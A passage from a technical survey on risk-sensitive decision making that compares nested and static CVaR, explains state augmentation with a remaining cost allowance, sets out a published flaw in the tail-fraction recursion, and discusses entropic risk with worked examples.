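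Gagne and Dayan compared committed, re-planning and nested agents in a simulated grid. The agent starts in the top row and earns 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move can accidentally push it down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 18%, the committed agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, where an agent just starting with the same α would head left and quit. The re-planning agent sets off to the right but turns back after an accident pushes it down. The nested agent heads left from the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike.

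### The nested recursion and its price

Write R_t(s) for the nested risk of the cost still to come from state s at step t. It is zero at the end of the run, and before that

R_t(s) = min over actions a of CVaR_α[ c + R_{t+1}(s′) ],

where c is the cost of the step and s′ is the next state, both random as seen from s. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, credit the underlying theorem to Andrzej Ruszczyński. Risk measures built up in this way from coherent one-step measures are time consistent and, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. The one-step measures may differ from step to step and needn't be CVaR. The recursion looks only at the present state, so an agent that minimises nested CVaR can ignore how it got there.

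The nested CVaR is time-consistent, but it can be far from the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose there are ten independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 10%, and let α = 10%. The last step alone has a CVaR of 1, since the worst 10% of outcomes are those in which it costs 1. Each earlier step adds another 1, so the nested CVaR is 10, a total that only one run in ten billion reaches. The static CVaR, which is computed once on the total, is about 2.85.

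The dual form from the previous section explains the gap. Static CVaR is the highest average cost when the probability of each complete run may grow by a factor of at most 1/α. Nested CVaR allows that factor at every step. Over ten steps with α = 10%, a run's probability may therefore grow by a factor of up to ten billion, which is just enough to make the run with ten mishaps certain.

In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent using nested CVaR with α = 10% chooses between a certain loss of 4 and a route where a loss of 5 lies behind four successive 10% chances. The loss of 5 has a probability of one in 10,000, but the agent takes the certain loss of 4 because each stage of the nested calculation treats its 10% chance as a certainty. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a task in which each stage gains 1 with a probability of 90% and loses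 1 otherwise. If the agent applies CVaR to the total, more stages make the task more attractive, because the gains build up. With nested CVaR and α below 20%, every added stage makes the task look worse by the same amount.

A nested value is also hard to interpret. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that such a measure could be "overly conservative", and the paper adds that the result has no immediate relation to the original measure. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also criticises nested measures as hard to interpret. The value also depends on how one divides the run into steps. If an operator groups the ten steps above into two blocks of five and applies CVaR once per block, the nested CVaR falls from 10 to about 3.8. A company that sets a nested limit of 5 for its coding agent would therefore reject the agent's behaviour if it counted each command as a step, but accept the same behaviour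 if it counted each session as one.

Iancu and colleagues show that nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, so a nested limit is not always more cautious than a static one. In the coin-toss example, both states after the toss have a CVaR of 20, so the nested value before it is also 20, while the static CVaR is 28. An agent could therefore meet a nested limit of 25 and still have an average cost of 28 over its worst 5% of runs. To guarantee an upper bound on static CVaR, the final steps of the recursion must use the worst case instead of CVaR.

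Nesting also does not stop a limit from breaking later. The average is a nested measure, since averaging the next step's averages gives the overall average, but the lottery winner's limit on the average still broke. Chow and Pavone therefore treat the remaining allowance as an extra variable that the planner sets for each possible next state.

### Is the inconsistency irrational?

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), entropic risk is, under fairly general assumptions, the only time-consistent measure of this kind that depends only on the probabilities of the costs. If the measure must also be coherent, only the average and the worst case remain. An operator who wants a CVaR limit on the total cost, with α strictly between 0 and 100%, must accept time inconsistency, and researchers disagree about how bad that is.

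Chow and Pavone, in their paper on the lottery problem, call the behaviour that static measures produce "irrational". In one of their examples, which uses a variance limit, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. The agent can reduce the variance to zero by choosing a second-stage cost of 20 whenever the first stage cost 0, so that the total is always 20. Under a variance limit below 25 it has to do this, which adds 10 in avoidable cost after a lucky first stage.

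This is a good argument against variance, but it doesn't apply to CVaR. The wasteful plan never costs less than the other plan and sometimes costs more. CVaR is monotone, one of the four properties of a coherent measure, so the wasteful plan never has the lower CVaR. The committed traveller's plan isn't wasteful in this sense, because it is slower than the direct route in some cases but 40 minutes faster in others. Only the traveller who re-plans loses time in every case. The charge of irrationality therefore seems to apply to re-planning with a static measure, but not to committing to a plan.

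If a traveller in busy traffic has good reason to fear a 160-minute journey, they should have feared it at A as well and chosen a smaller α. At α = 4%, the plan through B′ scores 160 and the direct route scores 120, so the traveller takes the direct route. The detour isn't the best plan from A at any α.

The better objection to commitment is that a decision shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen. The committed traveller who reaches B′ in busy traffic accepts a 20% chance of a 150-minute drive because busy traffic was improbable at departure, even though the traffic is now known to be busy. Osogami and Morimura imagine a second traveller who starts at B′ at that moment. Both travellers face the same roads and use the same risk measure, but they choose different routes.

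How much weight this deserves depends on who bears the risk. An operator that pays for a thousand journeys should expect about 200 in busy traffic. Re-planning adds 29 minutes to the average busy journey, or about 5,800 minutes in all, which the operator has no reason to accept if the limit applies to the whole set of journeys. But a patient whose treatment has started badly gets little comfort from knowing that most treatments go well. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make roughly this division. They recommend static CVaR where bad situations only cost more, as in finance, and nested CVaR for clinical treatment or unmanned helicopters, where catastrophic states are unacceptable at any stage. The division is sensible, but nested CVaR doesn't forbid catastrophic states. It multiplies their probability by at most 1/α per step, so a sufficiently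 small probability stays small.

A recent experiment fits the view that each approach does best by its own standard. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained agents to hedge a one-year option on several shares by trading shares daily. The agent trained on static CVaR better limited the risk of the final result. The agent trained on nested CVaR had consistently lower risk over shorter horizons, and its risk fell as expiry approached, while the static agent's risk rose. The experiment used a simulated market and a single kind of option, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other tasks.

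Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that time consistency depends on the risk measures used at later steps, which need not be the measure used at the start. For any policy that no other policy beats in every outcome, they construct nested measures under which that policy is time consistent. The construction compares each alternative with the given policy only in outcomes where the alternative does no better, so no alternative ranks above it.

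That makes consistency fairly easy to achieve. If the traveller's remaining journey from B′ counts as one step and the committed plan is the given policy, then in busy traffic the constructed measure would compare the detour with the planned road only when the planned road takes 70 minutes, and the detour would look 45 minutes worse. The measure would leave out the 150-minute drives, which are the outcomes a tail constraint is meant to control. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the chosen policy and on more than the probabilities of the costs. Their result shows that an inconsistent plan needn't be incoherent, but an operator can't use such a measure to decide whether the plan was safe to begin with.

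## Policies that keep track of past cost or remaining risk

The committed traveller left A with a tail fraction of 20%, but in busy traffic at B′ had to compare the roads by their average travel time. The right comparison depends on how the journey has gone so far and on the α chosen at departure, so it can't be determined from the roads and traffic at B′ alone. A policy that minimises the CVaR of a whole run therefore generally needs some record of the past. Adding such a record to the state is called *state augmentation*. One version records the cost so far and gives correct results. Another records the tail fraction that still applies, and many researchers mistakenly believed for eight years that it gave correct results too.

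### A two-stage example

Suppose a run has two stages. Stage one costs 0 or 8 with equal probability, which the agent cannot influence. In stage two, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the lower expected cost, 2. The objective is to minimize the CVaR of total cost at α = 50%.

| Stage-two choice | Possible totals | Average | CVaR, α = 50% |
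|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3 (50%), 11 (50%) | 7 | 11 |
| Always gamble | 0 (40%), 8 (40%), 10 (10%), 18 (10%) | 6 | 10.4 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 8 | 0 (40%), 10 (10%), 11 (50%) | 6.5 | 11 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 8 | 3 (50%), 8 (40%), 18 (10%) | 6.5 | 10 |

The best policy takes the safe option after a good first stage and gambles after a bad one. An agent that doesn't know what the first stage cost has to behave the same way in both cases, so its lowest possible CVaR is 10.4. Tossing a coin between the two options doesn't help, because a mixture's CVaR is never below that of the better option. An agent can meet a CVaR limit of 10.2, but only if it remembers the first stage.

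### The remaining allowance

The formula for CVaR as the minimum over z of z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α explains the odd-looking result. To find the best policy, one has to minimise this expression over policies as well as over z, and because both operations are minimisations, their order doesn't matter. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, used this to turn the problem into a family of ordinary MDPs. (Average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR.) Their method has four steps:

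1. Fix a number z, which acts as an allowance of free cost for the whole run.
2. Add the remaining allowance b, which is z minus the cost so far, to the state. A step that costs c lowers it from b to b − c.
3. Solve an MDP in which the steps themselves cost nothing and the run ends with a single charge for any overspend, (C − z)⁺. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected charge, W(z).
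4. Repeat this for other values of z, and keep the one with the smallest z + W(z)/α.

Two runs in the same state at the same step with the same allowance have the same possible final charges, however they got there. Bäuerle and Ott therefore call the allowance a "sufficient statistic", and they prove that no policy that uses the complete history does better. If later costs are discounted, the planner also divides the allowance by the discount factor after each step.

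In the two-stage example, an agent that enters stage two with allowance b expects the following final charges:

- playing safe: 3 − b if b is below 3, and otherwise 0;
- gambling: 2 − b if b is negative, 0.2 × (10 − b) if b is between 0 and 10, and otherwise 0.

The gamble is better when b is below 1.25, and the sure cost is better between 1.25 and 10. Above 10, neither option can exceed the allowance. With these choices, z + W(z)/α falls from 12 at z = 0 to 10 at z = 3 and stays there until z = 8, so the lowest CVaR is 10. With z = 5, for example, the agent has an allowance of 5 after a first stage that cost 0, so it takes the sure cost. After a first stage that cost 8, its allowance is −3, so it gambles.

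The tail fraction α first appears in step 4. The rule "gamble if the allowance is below 1.25" is the same for every α, and α only determines the starting allowance. At α = 10%, the best z is 11, so the agent still has an allowance of 3 after a first stage that cost 8, and it plays safe in both cases.

A local search over z can miss the minimum. In the example, z + W(z)/α rises from 10 at z = 8 to 11 at z = 9.25 and stays at 11 until z = 11. A search that starts at z = 10 finds no improvement nearby and may return the always-safe policy, with a CVaR of 11. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function is in general not convex and that each evaluation requires solving an MDP. They also show that the function can't change by more than (1 + α)/α per unit of z. At α = 5% that limit is 21, so a planner who tests values 0.1 apart across the whole range of possible totals comes within about 1 of the minimum.

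The same construction works when CVaR is a constraint rather than the objective. For a fixed z, capping the expected final charge at α(d − z) guarantees that the CVaR is at most d. The planner can then maximise reward in an ordinary constrained MDP, using linear programming if there are few enough augmented states, and search over z as before.

### Behaviour after the allowance runs out

Once the allowance has reached zero, every further unit of cost adds one unit to the final charge. The expected charge is then the overspend so far plus the expected remaining cost. The agent can no longer change the overspend, so it picks the option with the lowest expected remaining cost and ignores how widely the outcomes vary. This is why it gambles after a first stage that cost 8.

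The committed traveller behaved in the same way. A suitable z for that journey is 65 minutes. At B′ the traveller has used 10 minutes, and in busy traffic every road to C takes at least 70, more than the remaining 55. The traveller therefore takes the planned road, which has the lower average time.

This property is worrying in a safety constraint. Suppose the gamble in the two-stage example costs 20,000 with a probability of one in 10,000, and otherwise nothing. Its average is still 2, the best policy at α = 50% is still to take it after a first stage that cost 8, and the CVaR of that policy is still 10. If the costs are minutes of lost service, an agent that has already caused an eight-minute outage accepts a small risk of a two-week outage to avoid three more minutes of certain downtime. Its plan is optimal, and a checker would correctly certify that it meets a CVaR limit of 10.

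A smaller α discourages this gamble. At α = 10%, the same policy has a CVaR of 18, compared with 11 for always playing safe. But a smaller α only makes runs exhaust their allowance less often. Once a run has exhausted it, the agent still minimises average cost. An operator who wants caution in those runs needs a further requirement, such as a separate limit that applies after an incident.

An example from Bäuerle and Ott shows how much the best policy can depend on α. A gambler starts with 5 units of capital and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning, and may stake any whole number of units up to the current capital. At α = 87.7%, the best policy is to stake everything every time. The gambler then has a 67% chance of ending with nothing and otherwise ends with 160 units. At α = 2.5%, the best policy is never to bet. At α = 50.8%, the best policy's worst outcomes averaged about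 12 units over 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything. The starting allowance grows as α falls.

Bäuerle and Ott also use the allowance to address the objection of time inconsistency. An operator could specify z directly instead of α. The agent would then minimise its expected overspend at the start, and at every later point its expected overspend beyond the remaining allowance. The plan stays optimal by this standard, and later decisions don't depend on events that can no longer happen. However, z is harder to justify in advance than a statement about the worst 5% of runs, because the tail fraction that corresponds to a given z depends on the resulting policy.

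### The remaining risk level

In 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a different record, the tail fraction that applies to the rest of the run. It comes from the dual form of CVaR, with an imagined adversary choosing the changed probabilities. A theorem of Pflug and Pichler breaks this up into steps. Suppose the current tail fraction is y. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) of at most 1/y, and the tail fraction in s′ becomes y · ξ(s′). For a fixed policy that takes action a in state s at cost c,

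CVaR_y(s) = c + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{yξ(s′)}(s′),

where the new probabilities P · ξ must add up to 1.

Under the best policy in the two-stage example, the adversary doubles the probability that the first stage costs 8 and reduces the probability of the other outcome to zero. The tail fraction after a cost of 8 therefore rises from 50% to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the plain average, so the result is 8 + 2 = 10. For the traveller, the adversary multiplied the probability of busy traffic by 5.

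Tracking the tail fraction was practical because it always lies between 0 and 1, while an allowance can range over every possible total cost. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every α and every starting state. Chow and colleagues computed the values on a grid of tail fractions, interpolated between them, and demonstrated the method on path-planning problems with thousands of states.

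To find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one, they let the agent choose the best action at each step of the recursion, separately for each state and tail fraction. They stated as theorems that this gives the lowest possible CVaR and an optimal policy. This holds in the two-stage example, where the recursion gives 10 and selects the right action in each case.

### The error in the recursion

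Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the claim is false in general, no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher values of CVaR are better.

A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 the agent receives 10 whatever it does. In state 1 it can take 0 for certain, or accept a gamble that loses 50 with a probability of 40% and pays 100 with a probability of 60%. The tail fraction is 50%. If the agent takes the sure 0, the worse half of its runs are those that begin in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, 20% of all runs lose 50 and the rest of the worse half pay 10, which gives

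(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

In the recursion, let q be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. The tail fraction in that state is also q. The gamble's average over its worst fraction q is above 0 only when q exceeds 60%, so the agent takes the sure 0 for smaller q and gambles for larger q. The value of the run is 10 × (1 − q) in the first case and 90q − 50 in the second. The adversary minimizes this value by choosing q = 60%, where both expressions equal 4. The recursion therefore gives a CVaR of 4, which no policy achieves.

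The mistake is in the order of the choices. An agent with a real policy has to settle on its action in state 1, and the adversary then picks the worst q for that action: 100% against the sure 0, and 40% against the gamble. In the recursion the adversary chooses q first and the agent responds to it. If the adversary puts more weight on state 1 to punish an agent that takes the sure 0, the agent switches to the gamble, which has a high average. In symbols, the true problem is

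max over policies of ( min over q ), and the recursion computes min over q of ( max over policies ).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, but Chow and colleagues had assumed the two are equal. Bäuerle and Ott avoid the problem by exchanging the order of two minimisations.

The wrong value can also lead to a wrong action. At q = 60% the two actions tie, so a program could select the gamble, which has a true CVaR of −14. The recursion can overestimate the CVaR but never underestimates it, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety check. An operator who requires a CVaR of at least 2 would conclude that a suitable policy exists, although none does. A finer grid doesn't correct this error.

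Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the recursion, including one that applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect the error went unnoticed because the recursion is correct for evaluating a policy and fails only when used to choose one.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that, for a policy that depends on the tail fraction, the reported value equals the true CVaR exactly when some assignment of tail fractions to all possible histories meets three conditions. The fractions must reproduce the weights that CVaR gives to complete runs. At each step, the fractions in the next states must average to the current one. The action that the policy prescribes for each fraction must also be the action that the agent took.

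In the counterexample, no assignment of tail fractions is consistent with the policy it produces. The recursion's policy takes the sure 0 when the tail fraction in state 1 is low and gambles when it is above 60%. If the agent takes the sure 0, all runs through state 1 belong to the worse half, so the tail fraction there is 100%, and the policy at that fraction is to gamble. If the agent gambles, only the runs that lose 50 belong to the worse half, so the tail fraction is 40%, and the policy at that fraction is to take the sure 0.

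Godbout and Durand also show that no algorithm that stores only the state and the tail fraction can deliver the promised single policy for all α. In a version of the example with a third action, the best action in state 1 is different for α = 25%, 50% and 75%, but the tail fraction on arrival in state 1 is 50% in all three cases, so a single table would need three different actions in the same entry. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, as with methods that track accumulated cost. Methods that track accumulated cost don't seem to need this restriction, because α affects only the starting allowance, and one table of actions by state and remaining allowance works for every α.

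### What remains valid

The step-by-step formula still gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's choices, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. A checker can therefore use the formula to evaluate a policy that someone else has found, including one that depends on past cost, if the state includes that cost. Hau and colleagues also point out that their counterexample doesn't affect methods based on accumulated cost or reward.

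A similar recursion works for the quantile, even for choosing a policy. A run may exceed the level v with a probability of at most α, and the planner can divide this permitted probability among the possible next states, as long as the shares average to at most α. The planner chooses both the division and the actions for the agent's benefit, so there is no adversary who must move second. In the two-stage example with α = 10%, the best division permits no exceedance after a free first stage and a 20% chance of it after a first stage that cost 8. The agent then plays safe in the first case and gambles in the second, and its total exceeds 8 in exactly 10% of runs. No policy has a lower quantile at that α. Hau and colleagues corrected an earlier version of this recursion, which used a weak inequality where its definition of the quantile required a strict one.

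The problem is worse for *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR) than for CVaR. For costs, EVaR is the minimum over θ > 0 of (1/θ) log(E[exp(θC)]/α). In its dual form, the adversary may change the probabilities as long as their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the originals, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most log(1/α). Ni and Lai proposed a recursion for EVaR in 2022, but Hau and colleagues show that it can give the wrong value even in an MDP with only one available action, where there is no policy to choose.

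The recursion understates the risk because it considers only one of the many ways the adversary can divide its budget between the current step and later ones. Hau and colleagues derive a corrected formula that searches over all the divisions. This formula evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but using it to choose a policy fails for the same reason as with CVaR.

### The recursion as a measure in its own right

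Eugene Feinberg and Rui Ding had relied on the recursion in earlier work. In *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (2022), they instead treat the number it computes as the optimum of a new risk measure, *dynamically augmented CVaR* (DCVaR). They describe the problem as a game between the agent and Nature, who assigns the tail fractions. For a policy without randomisation, ordinary CVaR is the worst expected cost when Nature may use any strategy. Nature's most harmful strategy may then require knowledge of what the agent will do later, and they see this as the source of the time inconsistency. DCVaR restricts Nature to strategies that are optimal for it in the whole game, against an agent that also plays well. DCVaR is time consistent, and Feinberg and Ding give an algorithm that constructs a policy with the lowest DCVaR for a chosen initial α.

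They call DCVaR a more natural objective than CVaR. The counterexample of Hau and colleagues shows a serious weakness in using it as a safety limit. In that example, nature's optimal strategy gives state 1 a probability of 60%. Against this strategy the sure 0 and the gamble are both worth 4, so both have a DCVaR of 4, although their CVaRs are 0 and −14. Any limit on DCVaR that allows the sure 0 therefore also allows the gamble, whose worse half of runs averages a loss of 14.

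For costs, DCVaR is never higher than CVaR, so a policy that meets a limit on DCVaR may still exceed the same limit on CVaR. But if the lowest DCVaR that any policy achieves is above d, then no policy can meet a CVaR limit of d. And if a known policy has a CVaR close to that lowest DCVaR, its CVaR is also close to the lowest possible.

### Charging for overspend as it happens

The allowance method remains the reliable way to find a policy, but it gives a learning algorithm little feedback. Bäuerle and Ott's MDP assigns no cost until the run ends, so an agent that learns by trial and error has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions caused the final cost. Endless runs with discounting also have no last step at which to assign the cost. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, show that the only bounded solution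 of the original recursion is then zero everywhere, so a computation that starts from a bounded guess converges to this useless answer.

Their remedy is to charge for each increase in the overspend as soon as it occurs. In terms of costs and without discounting, a step that costs c when the remaining allowance is b incurs the charge

(c − b)⁺ − (−b)⁺.

The charge is zero while the allowance covers the cost, c − b for the step that exhausts the allowance, and the full cost c for every step after that. Over a run, these charges add up to the final overspend minus any overspend at the start. In the two-stage example with z = 5, a first stage that costs 8 incurs a charge of 3. If the agent then gambles and loses, it is charged another 10, for a total of 13, which equals the final overspend of 18 − 5. The best policies are unchanged. With discounting, the new recursion has a single bounded solution,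 and iterating from any bounded starting guess converges to it.

Once the agent observes a cost, the new allowance can be calculated, so Muni and colleagues use each observed step to update the estimates for every allowance on their grid, as if the run had begun with a different z. They tested the method on a simulated robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and that does not always move as intended. As α fell, the robot switched from the short route past the craters to a longer, safer one. The learning algorithm's results closely matched an exact calculation except for α between 50% and 60%, where the preferred route changes. The experiments covered only small problems with a table entry for every state, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

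### How much memory the agent needs

If all costs are whole numbers, the allowance needs no rounding. The starting allowance never has to exceed the largest possible total, M, and all allowances at or below zero lead to the same choices, so each state needs at most M + 1 versions. That is 19 in the two-stage example and 20,001 for a coding agent that could lose up to 20,000 minutes of service, which is manageable for a small model but too many for a large one. If the first step can add 1 to the total, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, each step doubles the number of possible totals, so the memory can also grow exponentially with the length of the run.

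When costs are fractional, the planner has to round the remaining budget. Rounding down understates it, so the calculated CVaR is at least as high as the true CVaR of the resulting policy. If the calculated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is too. Muni and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for rewards, along with a bound in the other direction from rounding up. With grid spacing Δ and discount factor γ, each bound lies within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best CVaR. This guarantee is weak for small tails. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5%, it allows an error of 1,980 grid steps. In the robot experiment, the two bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer. By contrast, refining the grid for the remaining risk level may leave an error in the unsafe direction.

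In several recent papers on learning, the policy keeps this kind of record. The learner in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) acts in the original MDP and tracks one extra number, the residual budget, which may become negative. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies learning from previously recorded data and separately defines the shortfall from the optimum for policies that keep their budget on a grid. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks accumulated cost for static risk measures more generally. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a policy with this record does not need to randomise when CVaR is the objective. Randomisation can be useful again when the agent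 has a separate reward and a limit on CVaR, as with the coin-tossing agent under a limit on the average.

The record a policy needs depends on how costs combine. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, consider storm drains, where the highest water level during a storm can matter more than the sum of the levels over time. Their controller tracks the highest cost so far instead of the total. The rest of the method is the same, including the search over z, and they acknowledge that the larger state limits the size of problem it can handle. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the agent decides only when to stop, and its payoff depends only on the state and time at which it stops, so it needs no record beyond the current state and time.

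A language-model agent whose state includes its transcript and its cost to date, as in the work of Pan and colleagues, can in principle keep track of its remaining allowance if it also knows the starting allowance z and learns of costs when they arise. An agent that learns of an outage an hour late spends that hour acting on an allowance that is too large, so a CVaR calculated on the assumption that costs are reported promptly doesn't apply to it.

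Memory can also change what a guarantee covers when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares an adversary that fixes one wrong model before the run with an adversary that can change the model in response to events. Both do equal damage to the usual robust policies that depend only on the present state. The damage may differ for a policy that also depends on its remaining budget, and the paper gives an example of such a policy that exactly meets its limit against the first adversary but violates it against the second. A proof for an agent with memory must therefore specify whether model errors stay the same throughout a run or may vary with what has already happened.

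## Entropic risk

The best policies in the previous section had to remember what a run had already cost. Entropic risk can remove that need, because costs already incurred raise the score of every remaining option by the same amount. For a total cost C and a number θ > 0, the measure is

ρ_θ(C) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

with the natural logarithm. One takes the exponential of each run's cost, averages, and converts the result back into minutes. The exponential grows faster than the cost itself, so expensive runs count for more than their share.

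The entropic risk of a random cost is a *certainty equivalent*, the fixed cost that the measure ranks equal to the random one. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the idea to MDPs. They assumed the "delta property", which says that raising every outcome of a lottery by the same amount raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, the 1972 paper gave the field its name, and many researchers still use "risk-sensitive" to mean entropic risk.

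Entropic risk approaches the average cost as θ approaches 0, and the worst-case cost as θ grows. For small θ it is close to E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C), but unlike a variance penalty, it never rises when the cost of some outcomes falls. The three agents from the first section have the following entropic risks.

| Agent | CVaR, α = 5% | θ = 0.0001 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
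| A (always 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (100 in 1% of runs) | 20 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 54 |
| C (10,000 in 0.01% of runs) | 20 | 1.7 | 1,164 | 9,079 | 9,908 |

At θ = 0.01, entropic risk clearly separates agent B from agent C, which CVaR at 5% could not. It also comes close to a worst-case measure for agent C. If a loss M has probability p and θM is large, the entropic risk is roughly M − log(1/p)/θ, which for agent C is 10,000 − 921 = 9,079. Making agent C's outage a hundred times rarer would only lower this to 8,618.

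### Why past cost cancels out

Suppose a run has cost p so far and the rest of it will cost X. Then

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ(p + X))] = (1/θ) log( exp(θp) · E[exp(θX)] ) = p + ρ_θ(X).

The agent can't change p, so it should choose the option with the lowest ρ_θ(X), whatever p is. In the two-stage example, the best policy under CVaR at 50% gambled only after a bad first stage. Under entropic risk, the first stage doesn't affect the choice. The gamble (a 20% chance of a cost of 10) is better than the sure cost of 3 if θ is below about 0.104 and worse if θ is above that.

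The same factorisation gives a recursion. Let V(s) be the lowest entropic risk of the remaining cost from state s, with V = 0 at the end of the run. If an action costs c and leads to s′, then

E[exp(θ(c + rest))] = E[ exp(θc) · E[exp(θ · rest) | s′] ].

The lowest possible value of the inner average is exp(θV(s′)). Its multiplier exp(θc) is positive, so an agent that acts as well as possible from every s′ also minimises the outer average. Taking logarithms,

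V(s) = min over actions a of (1/θ) log E[exp(θ(c + V(s′)))].

With W(s) = exp(θV(s)), this becomes W(s) = min over a of E[exp(θc) · W(s′)]. This is ordinary dynamic programming, except that the costs multiply instead of adding. Some optimal policy is therefore time consistent, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out.

The recursion is a nested measure, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that without discounting it has the same value as the static measure. For the ten independent steps that each cost 1 with probability 10%, the entropic risk at θ = 1 is about 1.59, whether the steps are evaluated one at a time or in two blocks of five. Nested CVaR gave 10 for the single steps and 3.8 for the blocks. The traveller also no longer changes plans. At θ = 0.02 per minute, the route through B′ is best at departure, and in busy traffic the planned road from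 B′ still has a lower entropic risk than the detour (99 against 115).

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, count this independence from past cost as an advantage over CVaR, under which an agent can become reckless after large enough losses. The CVaR agent in the previous section accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 20,000 minutes after an outage. That gamble has an entropic risk of about 19,079 minutes at θ = 0.01, and an agent that minimises entropic risk refuses it both before and after an outage. But past cost sometimes ought to matter. A firm that can survive 30 lost minutes and has already lost 29 should be more cautious than one that has lost none, but an agent that minimises entropic risk treats the two firms identically.

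### When a policy without memory is enough

For runs with a fixed number of steps, *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the step number. The step number matters because whether a risk is worth taking can depend on how many steps remain.

If runs have no fixed length, a policy may not need even the step number. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that a stationary deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, minimises the entropic risk of undiscounted total cost. The result holds if the MDP has finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy eventually ends the run, and the lowest achievable risk is finite. Unlike earlier results, it does not require all rewards to have the same sign.

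The last condition can fail in a simple model. Suppose each step costs 0.2 and the run then continues with probability 90%. The average total cost is 2. The entropic risk is about 3.7 at θ = 0.4 and becomes infinite once θ reaches about 0.53, because the exponential weight on long runs then grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks.

The theorem also concerns an agent that minimises entropic risk. An agent that maximises a separate reward under an entropic limit may still benefit from memory. Suppose the first stage again costs 0 or 8 with equal probability, and the agent then works either quickly, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 5, or slowly, for no reward and no cost. With θ = 0.1 and a limit of 7, an agent that doesn't know what the first stage cost can work quickly in at most 38% of runs. An agent that remembers can do so in 55%, by always working quickly after a first stage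 that cost 0 and only occasionally after one that cost 8. Memory helps because the same extra cost adds more to exp(θC) when the run has already cost more. Memoryless policies are therefore enough to determine whether any policy can meet the limit, but the policy that earns the most reward within the limit may need a record of past cost.

### What discounting changes

If later costs shrink by a factor γ per step, the remaining cost enters the exponential as θγ times its value. The recursion becomes

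V_θ(s) = min over a of (1/θ) log E[exp(θ(c + γV_{θγ}(s′)))].

With discount factor γ, the agent acts with risk parameter θ at the first step, θγ at the second and θγ² at the third, so it becomes steadily less cautious. Jaquette (1976) studied this combination of risk and time preference in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*. In one of his examples, retold by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 90% and 5 otherwise. With a discount factor of 1/4 between choices and θ = 1, the best policy takes the second, safer gamble once and the first gamble ever after, even though the gambles on offer never change.

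The policy still doesn't need to know past cost, only the time. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, compute policies within any chosen error of the optimum that vary only during the first N steps, where N grows with the logarithm of the required precision. (Readers of that paper should note that it labels positive risk parameters "risk-seeking", although minimising E[exp(θC)] with positive θ penalises expensive runs.)

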